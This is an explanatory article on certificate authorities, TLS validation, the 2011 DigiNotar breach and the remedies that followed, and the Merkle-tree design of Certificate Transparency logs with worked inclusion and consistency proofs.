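# Certificate authority failures, Certificate Transparency, and public logs for AI model releases

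## How web certificates work and what a certificate authority can do

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates, which are electronic documents that bind a website's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers use certificates to tell a real website from an impostor, and they accept certificates from only a few dozen organisations. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts 43 CA owners in Google's programme for its Chrome browser. Some CAs have signed certificates they should not have, because of break-ins or carelessness. Browser vendors responded by requiring CAs to enter certificates in public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. Developers have since built similar logs for software releases, and some now sign and log AI models in the same way.

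A visit to one website shows most of what a CA does. When a customer in a café types bank.example into her browser to log in to her bank, her request crosses the café's wireless network, an internet provider and other companies' equipment. A dishonest operator anywhere along that path could answer in the bank's place. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in "https", has to protect her against this. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* aims to keep the connection private and unaltered even if an attacker controls the whole network.

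### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who knows a document's correct hash can therefore detect any change to the document.

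A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a document, the owner's software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. Computing the private key from the public key should take too long to be practical for any attacker.

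A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key signed a particular text, but not who that holder is. If a bank simply sent its public key to a customer using a café's Wi-Fi, the owner of the router could replace it with his own key. The customer would then accept the router owner's signatures as the bank's.

A certificate closes this gap by bringing in a third party whose public key the browser already has. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) defines the format the web uses. A certificate holds the name of its subject (here bank.example), the subject's public key, the name of the issuer, a serial number, start and end dates, and optional extensions. The issuing CA signs all of it. Any change would make the signature invalid, so the server can safely send the certificate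 over the café's network.

Before signing a certificate, the CA must check that the applicant controls the name. It typically asks the applicant to publish a random value on the site or in the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. An attacker who can redirect traffic close to the CA might pass this check, so the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's common rules, have required CAs since June 2026 to repeat it from at least four remote points on the internet. The minimum rises to five on 15 December. The check covers only control of the name, so a fraudster who registers a name that looks like the bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

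### The visit, step by step

A CA's most valuable possession is the private key of its root, the self-signed certificate at the top of its hierarchy. The Forum's rules allow a root to sign only when an authorised person deliberately gives the command. Intermediates, which are CA certificates signed by the root, do the everyday signing of other certificates. Hurst explains that a CA may deliberately run many intermediates so that trouble at one does less damage. The sequence from the bank's certificate through an intermediate to a root is called a chain.

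The browser needs a starting point that did not come over the café's network. The root store provides it: a list of root certificates that the browser or operating system vendor chooses and ships with the product. When the customer installed her browser, she accepted every CA on that list, probably without having heard of any of them.

With the root store in place, the visit runs as follows.

1. The browser sends a greeting with a random number and a temporary public value, its key share. The server replies with a key share of its own. From the two shares both ends compute the same secret keys, which an eavesdropper cannot do, and they encrypt everything that follows. The browser now has a private line, but it does not yet know to whom.
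2. The server sends its chain, with the bank's certificate first and the intermediate's after it. It may leave out the root, since the browser must already have that.
3. The browser checks the chain from the top. It uses the root's public key to verify the signature on the intermediate's certificate, takes the intermediate's public key from there, and uses that key to verify the signature on the bank's certificate. For both certificates it also checks the dates, the issuer's name and, if it can, whether the CA has since withdrawn the certificate. The intermediate's certificate must carry a mark that its subject is a CA. Without this mark the bank could use its own certificate to sign for other websites.
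4. The browser compares the name in the bank's certificate with the name that the customer typed.
5. The server proves that it holds the private key. This step matters because certificates are public, and anyone can copy the bank's. The server computes a hash of the whole conversation so far and signs it, and the browser verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate. A signature recorded during someone else's visit would not fit, because each conversation contains fresh random numbers and key shares.

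After a last exchange of check codes, which confirms that both ends saw the same conversation, the customer can send her password.

All this depends on the signature algorithms remaining secure. On 3 December, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that it intends Chrome to reject, from 15 March 2027, any chain in which a CA's key is of the type ECDSA P-256, one of the most common on the web. Anyone who could work out a CA's private key from its public key could sign certificates in that CA's name. According to Hurst, Mozilla has described a significant advance in breaking at least one widely used public-key system, though nobody has published what the advance is. He estimates that about 23% of all unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 CA key. The largest share comes from Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, which Hurst founded. A browser vendor can therefore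 set a date after which about a quarter of the web's certificates would no longer work in its browser.

### What an interceptor gains from a false certificate

Suppose the owner of the café's router wants the customer's password. He can make the router answer in the bank's place with a certificate he signed himself, but its chain doesn't lead to a root in the store, so the browser shows a warning. If he instead sends a copy of the bank's real certificate, he gets through the first four steps but fails at the fifth, because the private key is on the bank's server and he cannot sign without it.

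The attack works if the interceptor obtains a certificate for bank.example that a trusted CA has signed and that contains his own public key. He holds the matching private key, so his router passes every step of the browser's check. The router then opens a second connection to the real bank and relays messages between the two. The customer sees her usual account page and a secure connection, and the bank's server receives what looks like a normal login. The interceptor can read the password and change the account number on a payment. He doesn't need access to the bank's computers or its private key, so the bank can't prevent the attack by protecting that key.

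An attacker with a false certificate must also sit on the path between customer and bank or divert the traffic. A government that controls its national network already has the necessary position. The certificate does not let the attacker decrypt earlier conversations that he only recorded, because their keys came from temporary key shares. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch CA DigiNotar obtained a false certificate for Google's names, which attackers used to intercept email traffic in Iran (Zeltser, 2026, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*).

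### Any CA can sign for any name

The browser does not check whether the CA that signed the certificate is the one the bank hired. By default, a CA on another continent that the bank has never dealt with can sign a certificate for bank.example, and the chain will pass.

Cooper and colleagues describe an earlier design, a 1993 plan for secure e-mail, that placed all CAs in one strict hierarchy and let each certify only names beneath its own. A company's CA could vouch only for people in that company, and software could check this automatically. The web's standard drops this rule to allow more flexibility. A CA's certificate may include "name constraints", which limit the names the CA can sign for, but they are optional. A useful limit is hard to imagine for a CA that sells to the general public, because its next customer may have any kind of name.

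The bank's safety therefore depends on the worst CA in the root store. A small calculation gives a feel for this. Let there be *n* CAs, each with the same chance *p* of a compromise in a given year, and let these events be independent. All of them get through the year unharmed with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 100 CAs has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that CAs fail independently. With 43 CAs, the number of owners that Hurst counts, the result is 35%, and with 100 CAs at 0.1% each it is just under 10%. CAs that run the same software might fail together, which would make years with at least one failure rarer than the formula predicts and years with several failures more common.

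The percentages therefore deserve little weight. But if failures are independent, each additional CA with any chance of failure raises the total risk, however careful the others are. Assuming the same *p* for every CA also makes the system look safer than it is. If 99 CAs each have a risk of 0.1% and one careless CA has a risk of 20%, the total is about 28%, and most of it comes from the careless CA, which an attacker can seek out.

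The bank can publish a CAA (Certification Authority Authorization) record in the DNS, listing the CAs that may issue certificates for its name. The Forum has required CAs to check for these records since September 2017. The record helps against a mistake by an honest CA, but the browser doesn't repeat the CA's check, so an intruder who controls the CA's signing system can skip it.

### Supervision before public logs

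Browser vendors could not watch CAs at work, so they relied on auditors. An auditor compared a CA's procedures and controls with published criteria and wrote an opinion, which the vendor used to decide whether to include the CA's root certificate in its store. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and software vendors, did not adopt the first version of its industry-wide requirements until November 2011, and they took effect in July 2012. Under their own terms, the requirements bind a CA only once vendors adopt and enforce them.

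Vendors enforce the rules for CAs through their own policies. Under one version in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*, a CA that breaks the rules may lose its place in the root store or face limits on the certificates that Chrome accepts from it. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* describes the current procedure for joining the root store, in which a CA files its audits and other documents in a database shared by several vendors, then goes through an initial review and a period of public discussion.

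According to Zeltser, the original design assumed that CAs would not issue certificates fraudulently, that browsers would honour the withdrawal of bad ones, and that the list of roots would stay stable. Audits only partly support the first assumption, because an intruder can break into a CA months after an auditor has found its procedures sound. Auditors also work largely from the CA's own records, so an intruder who signs a certificate and then deletes the record may leave nothing for the next audit to find. Before public logs, nobody outside the CA had a full list of the certificates it had signed.

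### Revocation

A CA that learns of a bad certificate can revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. In the oldest method, the CA regularly publishes a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked. Cooper and colleagues point out that a revocation may not reach browsers until the next list appears, which can take an hour, a day or a week. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was meant to be faster. The browser queries the CA about a single certificate when the user visits the site.

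OCSP, which browsers use to ask a CA whether a certificate has been revoked, is a poor defence against an attacker who controls the network. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) explains that most browsers treat OCSP as "soft-fail", meaning they generally go ahead with the connection if they get no answer. The attacker therefore only has to block the request. OCSP also reveals to the CA which websites a person visits. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025.

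Firefox now checks for revoked certificates more reliably. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed record of revocations that desktop versions of the browser, from version 137 on, store on the user's computer, update every 12 hours and consult at every new connection. The browser therefore sends no query that the interceptor could block, and blocking the updates briefly gains him little. According to Mozilla, the record covers all revoked certificates and uses about 300 kilobytes of data a day, whereas other browsers' lists hold only a small fraction of them. *Managed TLS Under Migration* still describes revocation as rarely effective in practice. Both accounts can be true, since the protection depends on which program the customer uses. A program that doesn't check for revocation will accept a revoked certificate until it expires. The Forum has been shortening the longest permitted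 lifetime, which has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029.

Even if browsers checked for revocation perfectly, somebody would first have to discover the bad certificate. The Forum gives a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate if it obtains evidence that its check of the applicant's control over a name was unreliable, and five days for many other breaches of the rules, but both periods start only when the CA learns of the problem. The interceptor in the café shows his certificate only to the café's customers. The bank's server never receives a copy, and before public logs existed, the bank had no list to search for one.

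## The DigiNotar compromise of 2011

DigiNotar, the Dutch CA behind the false Google certificate used in Iran, began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates, certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, and certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's scheme. In the summer of 2011 an intruder spent about five weeks in its network and made its servers sign hundreds of false certificates.

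Most of what is known about the break-in comes from two reports by Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) gave preliminary findings after less than a week, before anyone had analysed the firewall logs. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report, drew on about 400 disk images of 265 systems and revised several of the early findings. It is the better guide where the two disagree.

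### From the web servers to the signing servers

On 17 June the intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated website software with known security holes. The intruder then placed a small file manager script on each server to upload tools and download data through DigiNotar's website.

The servers that signed certificates were much further inside the network. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments with a firewall between them, but the firewall's 156 rules included many exceptions. The firewall let a web server connect to a database server in the office network, and a file on that web server contained the database password in plain text. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the intruder used a password found this way to run programs on the database server. The first traces of the intruder there also date from 17 June. By 29 June the intruder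 was setting up tunnels for remote-desktop sessions, which let a person control a computer from elsewhere. The firewall let the tunnels through because they used the port that normally carries secure web traffic.

The intruder's first traces in the secure segment date from 1 July. Nobody has established how the intruder got in, because the earliest suspicious traffic came from a workstation that Fox-IT did not examine. About a day later, the intruder was using an administrator account on the signing servers. According to Prins, these servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single user name and password gave access to all of them, and the password was weak enough to crack by brute force. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection, and some contained hacking tools that antivirus software normally detects.

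Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the intruder controlled all eight CA servers, though their list of machines identified as compromised includes only six. The evidence for the other two is less direct, but they were in the same domain, and the administrator's password would have given the intruder access to them too.

DigiNotar's physical security was far stronger than its network security. The intruder reached the signing servers by remote desktop, which bypassed the physical controls. To reach the servers in person, an employee had to pass through a door with an electronic card, then a pair of interlocking doors, then a hand scanner with a PIN code.

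DigiNotar also protected its private keys with a hardware security module, which signs on request and never releases a key unencrypted. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN to activate a key. Once a key was active, an intruder who controlled a CA server could get signatures from the module without stealing the key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that many of DigiNotar's root and intermediate keys had been used to sign revocation lists automatically, which showed that those keys were active. DigiNotar could not produce records of when its staff had used the smartcards, except for the card for a retail payment service, which had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in.

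### Detection and silence

The intruder began trying to sign certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July, with a certificate covering all the subdomains of google.com. According to the logs, the intruder had issued 283 false certificates by midnight, and issued another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July.

DigiNotar had a daily automatic test that compared the certificates it had issued with its customer records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it flagged certificates with no matching record. By Prins's account, DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once, 129 more on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. The firm that regularly tested and audited DigiNotar's security reported on 27 July that the intruder had gained administrator rights on two CA servers. The next day DigiNotar found that someone in Iran had been checking whether one of the false certificates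 was still valid.

At the end of July the company nevertheless believed it had contained the break-in. It did not warn the browser vendors or the public.

DigiNotar had missed at least one certificate for Google's domains, made on 10 July. The logs that Hoogstraaten and colleagues analysed show the first checks of its validity on 30 July, though their timeline gives 27 July. These checks came from an Iranian IP address that had also connected to the hacked web server. The number of checks began to climb steeply on 4 August. Someone was now sending large numbers of Iranian users to fake Google sites, most likely by planting forged entries in DNS servers. Fox-IT inferred this method because the traffic repeatedly surged and collapsed, as it would when forged entries expired.

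On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning that his Chrome browser had displayed. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT.NL, which contacted DigiNotar the next day. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening, although one passage of the interim report gives the date as 29 July. The company's software had no record of the certificate, so staff created another with the same serial number and revoked that one.

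### Why Chrome raised the alarm

The false certificate passed every ordinary check, but Chrome rejected it because Google had added an extra test for its own sites a few months earlier.

ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a blog post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, describes Chrome's test. From version 13, Chrome contained a list of public keys for most Google sites, including keys of VeriSign, GeoTrust, Equifax and Google's own intermediate. Chrome refused the connection unless at least one key in the site's chain was on the list. The list held hashes of keys rather than of certificates, because CAs often reissue a certificate with the same key and a new date. Roots that a user or employer had installed by hand could override the list, so company filters and debugging tools would keep working. Only a very small subset of CAs could now vouch for Gmail, as the Chromium Blog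 (2011) noted in June, and that subset did not include DigiNotar.

This protected only people who used Chrome, and only on the sites in the list. In comments on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), several readers complained that US export rules prevented people in Iran from downloading the browser. The attacker had also made certificates for Yahoo, Skype, Facebook and Twitter, and the list in Chrome would have triggered no warning if the attacker had not targeted Google. DigiNotar's servers had also received validity checks for other unknown serial numbers, with up to 231 checks for a single number. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think these may reflect smaller attacks or the attacker's own tests.

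### How many victims, how many certificates

The estimate of about 300,000 victims comes from the OCSP queries that browsers send to check whether a certificate has been revoked. When a browser sent such a query about the false Google certificate, DigiNotar's server logged the IP address it came from. Fox-IT counted 298,140 different addresses. It calls this figure a very rough approximation of the number of users, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers sent no queries. Fox-IT's interim report placed over 99% of the addresses in Iran. Its final report put the share at 95% and found that the rest were mainly proxies and similar relay services.

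The same logs show that OCSP helped little. Under the standard, a server normally answered "good" for a serial number it had no record of, so DigiNotar's server answered "good" for the false certificate 654,313 times. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" for any serial number missing from its records.

The number of false certificates is even less certain. Fox-IT counted 531 by searching the logs of two CA servers for names that DigiNotar was unlikely to have approved, such as those of the CIA and Mossad. It found 446 on one server and 85 on the other. This search would have missed a false certificate with an unremarkable name. Investigators recovered 332 of the 531 certificates from DigiNotar's databases and one more from the Gmail user's post. The other 198 were known only from log entries, which gave a name but not the serial number needed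 to revoke the certificate.

The databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some may have come from software errors or abandoned requests, but the serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran had also turned up with no matching certificate, in a deleted file that Fox-IT recovered.

No one could trust the logs to be complete either, because the CA servers kept their own logs, and the intruder had full control of those servers and had deleted database records. Prins had seen no indication of certificates beyond the 531, and had found no deleted logs on the server that issued government certificates. The final report found that logging on that server had stopped for about eight hours in the early morning of 2 July, and concluded that no one could verify the true total.

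The only safe course was for browsers to reject every DigiNotar certificate, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. Browsers could not block the false certificates one by one because nobody had a full list. Accepting only certificates dated before the break-in would not have been safe either. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the CA software may have been able to copy an existing certificate, with the same serial number and dates, and change only the public key. A forged certificate might then look just like a legitimate one issued before the break-in.

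Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar permanently: the number of fraudulent certificates was unknown, attackers were already using them, and DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks even though some were for Mozilla's own site for browser extensions. Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011) explains that deleting the root from the store was insufficient because a DigiNotar certificate could still pass validation if another CA had also signed DigiNotar's key. An update on 6 September therefore marked the root and several intermediates as explicitly distrusted.

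Earlier in 2011 an intruder had obtained false certificates through Comodo, a much larger CA, and left the same Persian phrase that Fox-IT later found in a script at DigiNotar. Comodo detected the certificates and reported them immediately, and Mozilla blocked them without removing Comodo from its root store.

### The Dutch government's certificates

PKIoverheid certificates secured the vehicle and property registers and the service Dutch citizens used to log in to government websites. DigiNotar issued some of these certificates from an intermediate under the state's own root, so removing DigiNotar's root did not disable them. The government's emergency team told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued them through a separate process that the intruder had not compromised, and asked for an exemption. Mozilla agreed and did not block them in its first update.

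DigiNotar had insisted that its government certificates were safe, but later that week, on 2 September, it told GOVCERT.NL that the intruder had breached the server for those certificates. *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011) reports that the minister, Donner, then announced that the state was taking control of the company's operations. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and Mozilla dropped the exemption. Fox-IT never proved that the intruder had made a false government certificate, but according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), the government moved to other CAs because it could not rule this out.

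Replacing DigiNotar's certificates took time. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, but its PKIoverheid certificates were not revoked until 28 September. Certificates used for the tax administration remained in use, with extra security measures, even after a further round of revocations on 1 November. Fox-IT could not copy the disks of two systems because the tax and customs service could not do without those systems. The article *DigiNotar* calls the affair the first digital disaster in the Netherlands.

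### Three proposed remedies

One proposal was for browsers to compare the certificate they received from a site with those received by independent servers elsewhere on the internet. Two experimental systems, Perspectives and Convergence, did this. In the café, the router's false certificate would differ from the one those servers got from the bank. But large sites can trigger false alarms because they often use several certificates at once. One reader of Google's notice had seen many warnings of changed Google certificates in the preceding weeks and had assumed that Google was using several. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla, commenting under the removal notice, called the experiments intriguing but said Mozilla had no plans to build either into Firefox.

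Pinning had just worked, but Google could not keep a list for the whole web inside Chrome. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, 2013) describes the built-in list as effective but unable to scale. The day after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, *Certificate Pinning Extension for HSTS* (Evans and Palmer, 2011) proposed that each site send its own list of keys. The browser would remember the keys for a set period and refuse any chain that contained none of them. This would not protect a first visit, when the browser had no stored keys to compare, but on later visits the browser would reject certificates for that site from nearly every CA in the root store.

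Pinning could also block the genuine site. Suppose bank.example tells browsers to accept only one key for 60 days and then loses that key. Every customer who visited recently is locked out, and the bank cannot send a correction because the browser refuses the connection. A site could reduce this risk by pinning several keys in advance and keeping one in reserve. OWASP's *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, guidance from a software security organisation, says that the few browsers that supported the system dropped it because of outages and complexity. All of them had dropped it by 2019.

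The third remedy was to make CAs publish their certificates in public logs. Any CA could still sign for any name, but browsers would refuse a certificate that was missing from the logs. Under this rule, the intruder would have had to publish the Google certificate before using it, and Google could have found it weeks before the Gmail user in Iran saw his warning. The logs would also have held a list of DigiNotar's certificates outside its network, where its administrator's password gave no access. But that list would be more reliable than DigiNotar's own records only if outsiders could tell whether the log's operator had removed or altered an entry.

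## How an append-only log proves what it contains

A log operator controls the computers that store the log, so no design can stop a dishonest operator from deleting or changing entries. Certificate logs make such changes detectable instead. The operator regularly signs a single hash that depends on every entry, and supplies short proofs that let outsiders check the log without downloading it.

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper, introduced the scheme for certificates in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised the scheme but kept the same tree of hashes. The tree is older and came from work on a different problem.

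### From time-stamps to hash trees

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a way to prove that a digital document existed on a certain date, for example in a dispute over who had an idea first. An inventor's paper notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages, so it is hard to add a page later without leaving traces, but someone can change a computer file without leaving any. A time-stamping company could sign the document's hash together with the date, but a dishonest company could sign a false date.

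Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the time-stamps. Each certificate the time-stamping company issued would contain data from the previous request and a hash of the links before it. To back-date a document, the company would have to insert it earlier in the sequence, but other customers would already hold the later certificates, which would not match. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only remaining fraud was to fabricate a whole chain, long enough that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

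Checking such a chain is slow. If the challenger already trusts only one certificate in every *N*, he may have to follow *N* links to reach it. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, reduced this to about log₂ *N* steps by combining the documents' hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remained, which the service could print in a newspaper. This structure is called a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, who had used it in 1980 for a directory of public keys. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and its current hash was still appearing in the *New York Times* in 2018.

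### Building the tree

An entry in a certificate log consists mainly of a certificate and the time the log accepted it. Laurie, Langley and Kasper give two rules for hashing entries. In these rules, 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1, and || joins two strings end to end.

- The hash of one entry, called a leaf hash, is SHA-256(0x00 || entry).
- For a list of *n* entries, where *n* is more than 1, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. Hash the first *k* entries as one list and the remaining *n* − *k* as another. The hash of the whole list is SHA-256(0x01 || left || right), where left and right are those two results.

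The specification works through a log of seven entries, here called E0 to E6. The largest power of two below 7 is 4, so E0 to E3 go to the left and E4 to E6 to the right. The left half splits into two pairs. The right half has three entries, so it splits into a pair and a single entry. With the specification's letters for the hashes, the tree looks like this:

```
                 top
              /       \
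          k               l
        /   \           /   \
      g       h       i       j
     / \     / \     / \      |
    a   b   c   d   e   f     E6
    |   |   |   |   |   |
    E0  E1  E2  E3  E4  E5
```

The software first computes the seven leaf hashes: *a* is SHA-256(0x00 || E0), *b* is SHA-256(0x00 || E1), and so on up to *j* for E6. It then works upwards:

- *g* = SHA-256(0x01 || *a* || *b*)
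- *h* = SHA-256(0x01 || *c* || *d*)
- *i* = SHA-256(0x01 || *e* || *f*)
- *k* = SHA-256(0x01 || *g* || *h*)
- *l* = SHA-256(0x01 || *i* || *j*)
- top = SHA-256(0x01 || *k* || *l*)

If the operator changes one letter in E1, *b* changes, which changes *g*, *k* and the top hash. Swapping E0 and E1 also changes the top hash, because *b* || *a* is a different string from *a* || *b*. The top hash therefore depends on the order of the entries as well as their content.

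When an eighth entry arrives, it pairs with E6. The hash *l* and the top hash change, but *g*, *h*, *i* and *k* stay the same because each covers a full group of two or four entries. The hash of a full group never changes in a log that only grows, which keeps the proofs short.

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off an inner hash as a leaf hash. Without them, *g* would be SHA-256(*a* || *b*), which would also be the leaf hash of an entry made up of the 64 bytes *a* || *b*. The operator could then present those 64 bytes as an entry. A list of only two entries, *g* || *h* and *i* || *j*, would have the same top hash as the real list of seven. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf always starts with a different byte from the input for an inner hash, so the two hashes can match only if someone finds a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

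### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose E0 is a certificate for bank.example, and an auditor wants to check that it is in the log. The auditor has the entry and the operator's signed statement that the log has seven entries and a certain top hash. The operator gives the entry's position, 0, and sends three hashes: *b*, *h* and *l*. This list is the inclusion proof. The auditor then computes:

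1. *a* from E0, with the leaf rule;
2. *g* from *a* and the supplied *b*;
3. *k* from *g* and the supplied *h*;
4. the top hash from *k* and the supplied *l*.

If the result equals the signed top hash, E0 is in the log. The entry's position and the log's size determine how many hashes the proof contains and whether each goes on the left or the right, so the operator cannot rearrange them to make a false proof work.

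Now suppose the operator left out the bank's certificate and put another one, X, in its place. The signed top hash then depends on the leaf hash of X at position 0. The auditor starts from the bank's certificate and gets a different leaf hash. The operator can send any three hashes, but the auditor will reach the signed top hash only if two different inputs give the same output at some step. The operator would therefore have to find a SHA-256 collision.

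Each hash in the proof takes the auditor up one level, and each level up covers about twice as many entries. An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries therefore needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A log with 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) entries needs 31 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 992 bytes. Doubling the log adds 32 bytes. Without inclusion proofs, an auditor would have to download all the leaf hashes, about 69 gigabytes, and recompute the top hash from them. Some entries need fewer hashes because they sit on a shorter branch. For example, the proof for E6 contains only *i* and *k*.

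Engineers now plan to put inclusion proofs into certificates themselves. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) propose a certificate format with public logging built in. They want to limit the overhead from shorter certificate lifetimes and from the large signatures of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. An optional version for up-to-date browsers has no signatures. Google has added code for checking these proofs to its cryptographic library, BoringSSL.

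### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. A dishonest operator could sign a top hash on Monday, rewrite an old entry on Tuesday, sign a new top hash, and still produce valid inclusion proofs for each version. Earlier hash trees had mostly held data from an author everyone trusted, so their designers did not need to guard against this. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered a growing log whose only author is untrusted, and showed how the operator can efficiently prove that a later version preserves every entry in an earlier one. Laurie, Langley and Kasper call this a consistency proof, and describe their own tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's, apart from its handling of incomplete trees.

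In the seven-entry example, suppose the auditor recorded the top hash when the log had three entries. The tree splits three entries into two and one, so the old top hash was SHA-256(0x01 || *g* || *c*). To prove that the current log extends the old one, the operator sends *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The auditor makes two calculations.

- For the old log, the auditor combines *g* and *c*. The result must equal the top hash recorded earlier.
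- For the new log, the auditor combines *c* and *d* to get *h*, then *g* and *h* to get *k*, then *k* and *l*. The result must equal the new signed top hash.

Both calculations use the same *g* and *c*, which together cover E0, E1 and E2. If both results are right, those three entries are the same in both versions. The other two hashes, *d* and *l*, cover the four newer entries, which the auditor does not need to see.

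Suppose the operator rewrote E1 after the auditor recorded the old top hash. The new tree then has a different hash, *g*′, where the old tree had *g*. If the operator sends the original *g*, the first calculation succeeds but the second fails. If the operator sends *g*′, the first fails. Deleting E2, or inserting an entry before it, changes *g* or *c*, so at least one of the calculations fails for the same reason.

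This proof covers only the three oldest entries. If the operator replaced E4 just before signing the seven-entry log, this auditor would not notice, but someone who had recorded the top hash at five or six entries would. The more often auditors record the top hash, the less time an operator has to change an entry unnoticed.

Consistency proofs are also short. For a log of *n* entries, they contain at most log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For 2³¹ entries, the limit is 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. Some proofs are much shorter. The proof between a log's four-entry and seven-entry versions needs only the hash *l*, because the auditor already has *k*, the old top hash.

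Crosby and Wallach compared their tree with a simple chain of hashes in a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 megabytes of data with the chain and about 3 kilobytes with the tree. Extending a chain takes less work, since each new event requires only one step. But checking a chain means going through every event between the two points of interest, which soon takes more work than the chain saves.

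### What a tree head commits the operator to

The auditor relies on a signed statement called the tree head. In the 2013 specification, the signature covers 50 bytes of data: the protocol version, a label marking the data as a tree head, the time, the number of entries and the top hash. Each new tree head must have a later time than the one before.

By signing a tree head, the operator declares the number, content and order of the log's entries at a stated time. The hashes prove the order of the entries but do not prove the stated time, which rests on the operator's word. Printing the top hash in a newspaper, as the time-stamping service did, gives independent evidence that the entries existed by the newspaper's date. The tree head also does not cover everything the log stores. For example, a log keeps the chain of CA certificates behind each entry, but the 2013 rules leave this chain out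 of the leaf hash. Readers can check the chain through the signatures on the certificates.

Suppose someone holds a tree head for *m* entries and later receives one for a larger log, along with a valid consistency proof. Unless somebody has found a collision in the hash function, the first *m* entries are identical in both versions, so the operator hasn't altered, removed or reordered any of them. An intruder who steals the operator's signing key can sign a new tree head for a rewritten log, but he can't prove it consistent with an old one that someone else has kept.

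A signed tree head can also be used as evidence against the operator who signed it. Two signed tree heads with the same size but different top hashes prove misconduct to anyone who has the operator's public key. If the sizes differ, anyone with a full copy of the larger log can compute the top hash at the smaller size and compare it with the one the operator signed.

This works only if somebody keeps old tree heads and asks for proofs. Crosby and Wallach write, "Tamper-evidence requires auditing." If nobody has kept a tree head, the operator can rebuild the whole tree with different entries and sign it. The operator can also present a split view, showing different people different logs that are each consistent. Even careful auditors may miss this until they compare their tree heads.

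The guarantee also holds only while the hash function remains secure. The 2013 specification required SHA-256 for all logs, while the 2021 version lets each log choose from a list of approved functions. In 1992, Bayer and colleagues had described how to renew an old record with a new function. Before the old function fails, the holder time-stamps the document and its old certificate together using the new one. The combined record shows that both existed while forgery was still impractical. This corrected Haber and Stornetta's earlier suggestion to renew the certificate alone, which would have let someone able to find collisions attach that certificate to a different document.

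The log's proofs don't show that an entry is true. If an intruder tricks a CA into signing a certificate for bank.example and submits it, the log will accept it and produce valid proofs for it. The log does check that the certificate leads back to a root certificate on its list, which keeps out junk and identifies the CA responsible. The false Google certificate from DigiNotar would have passed this check.

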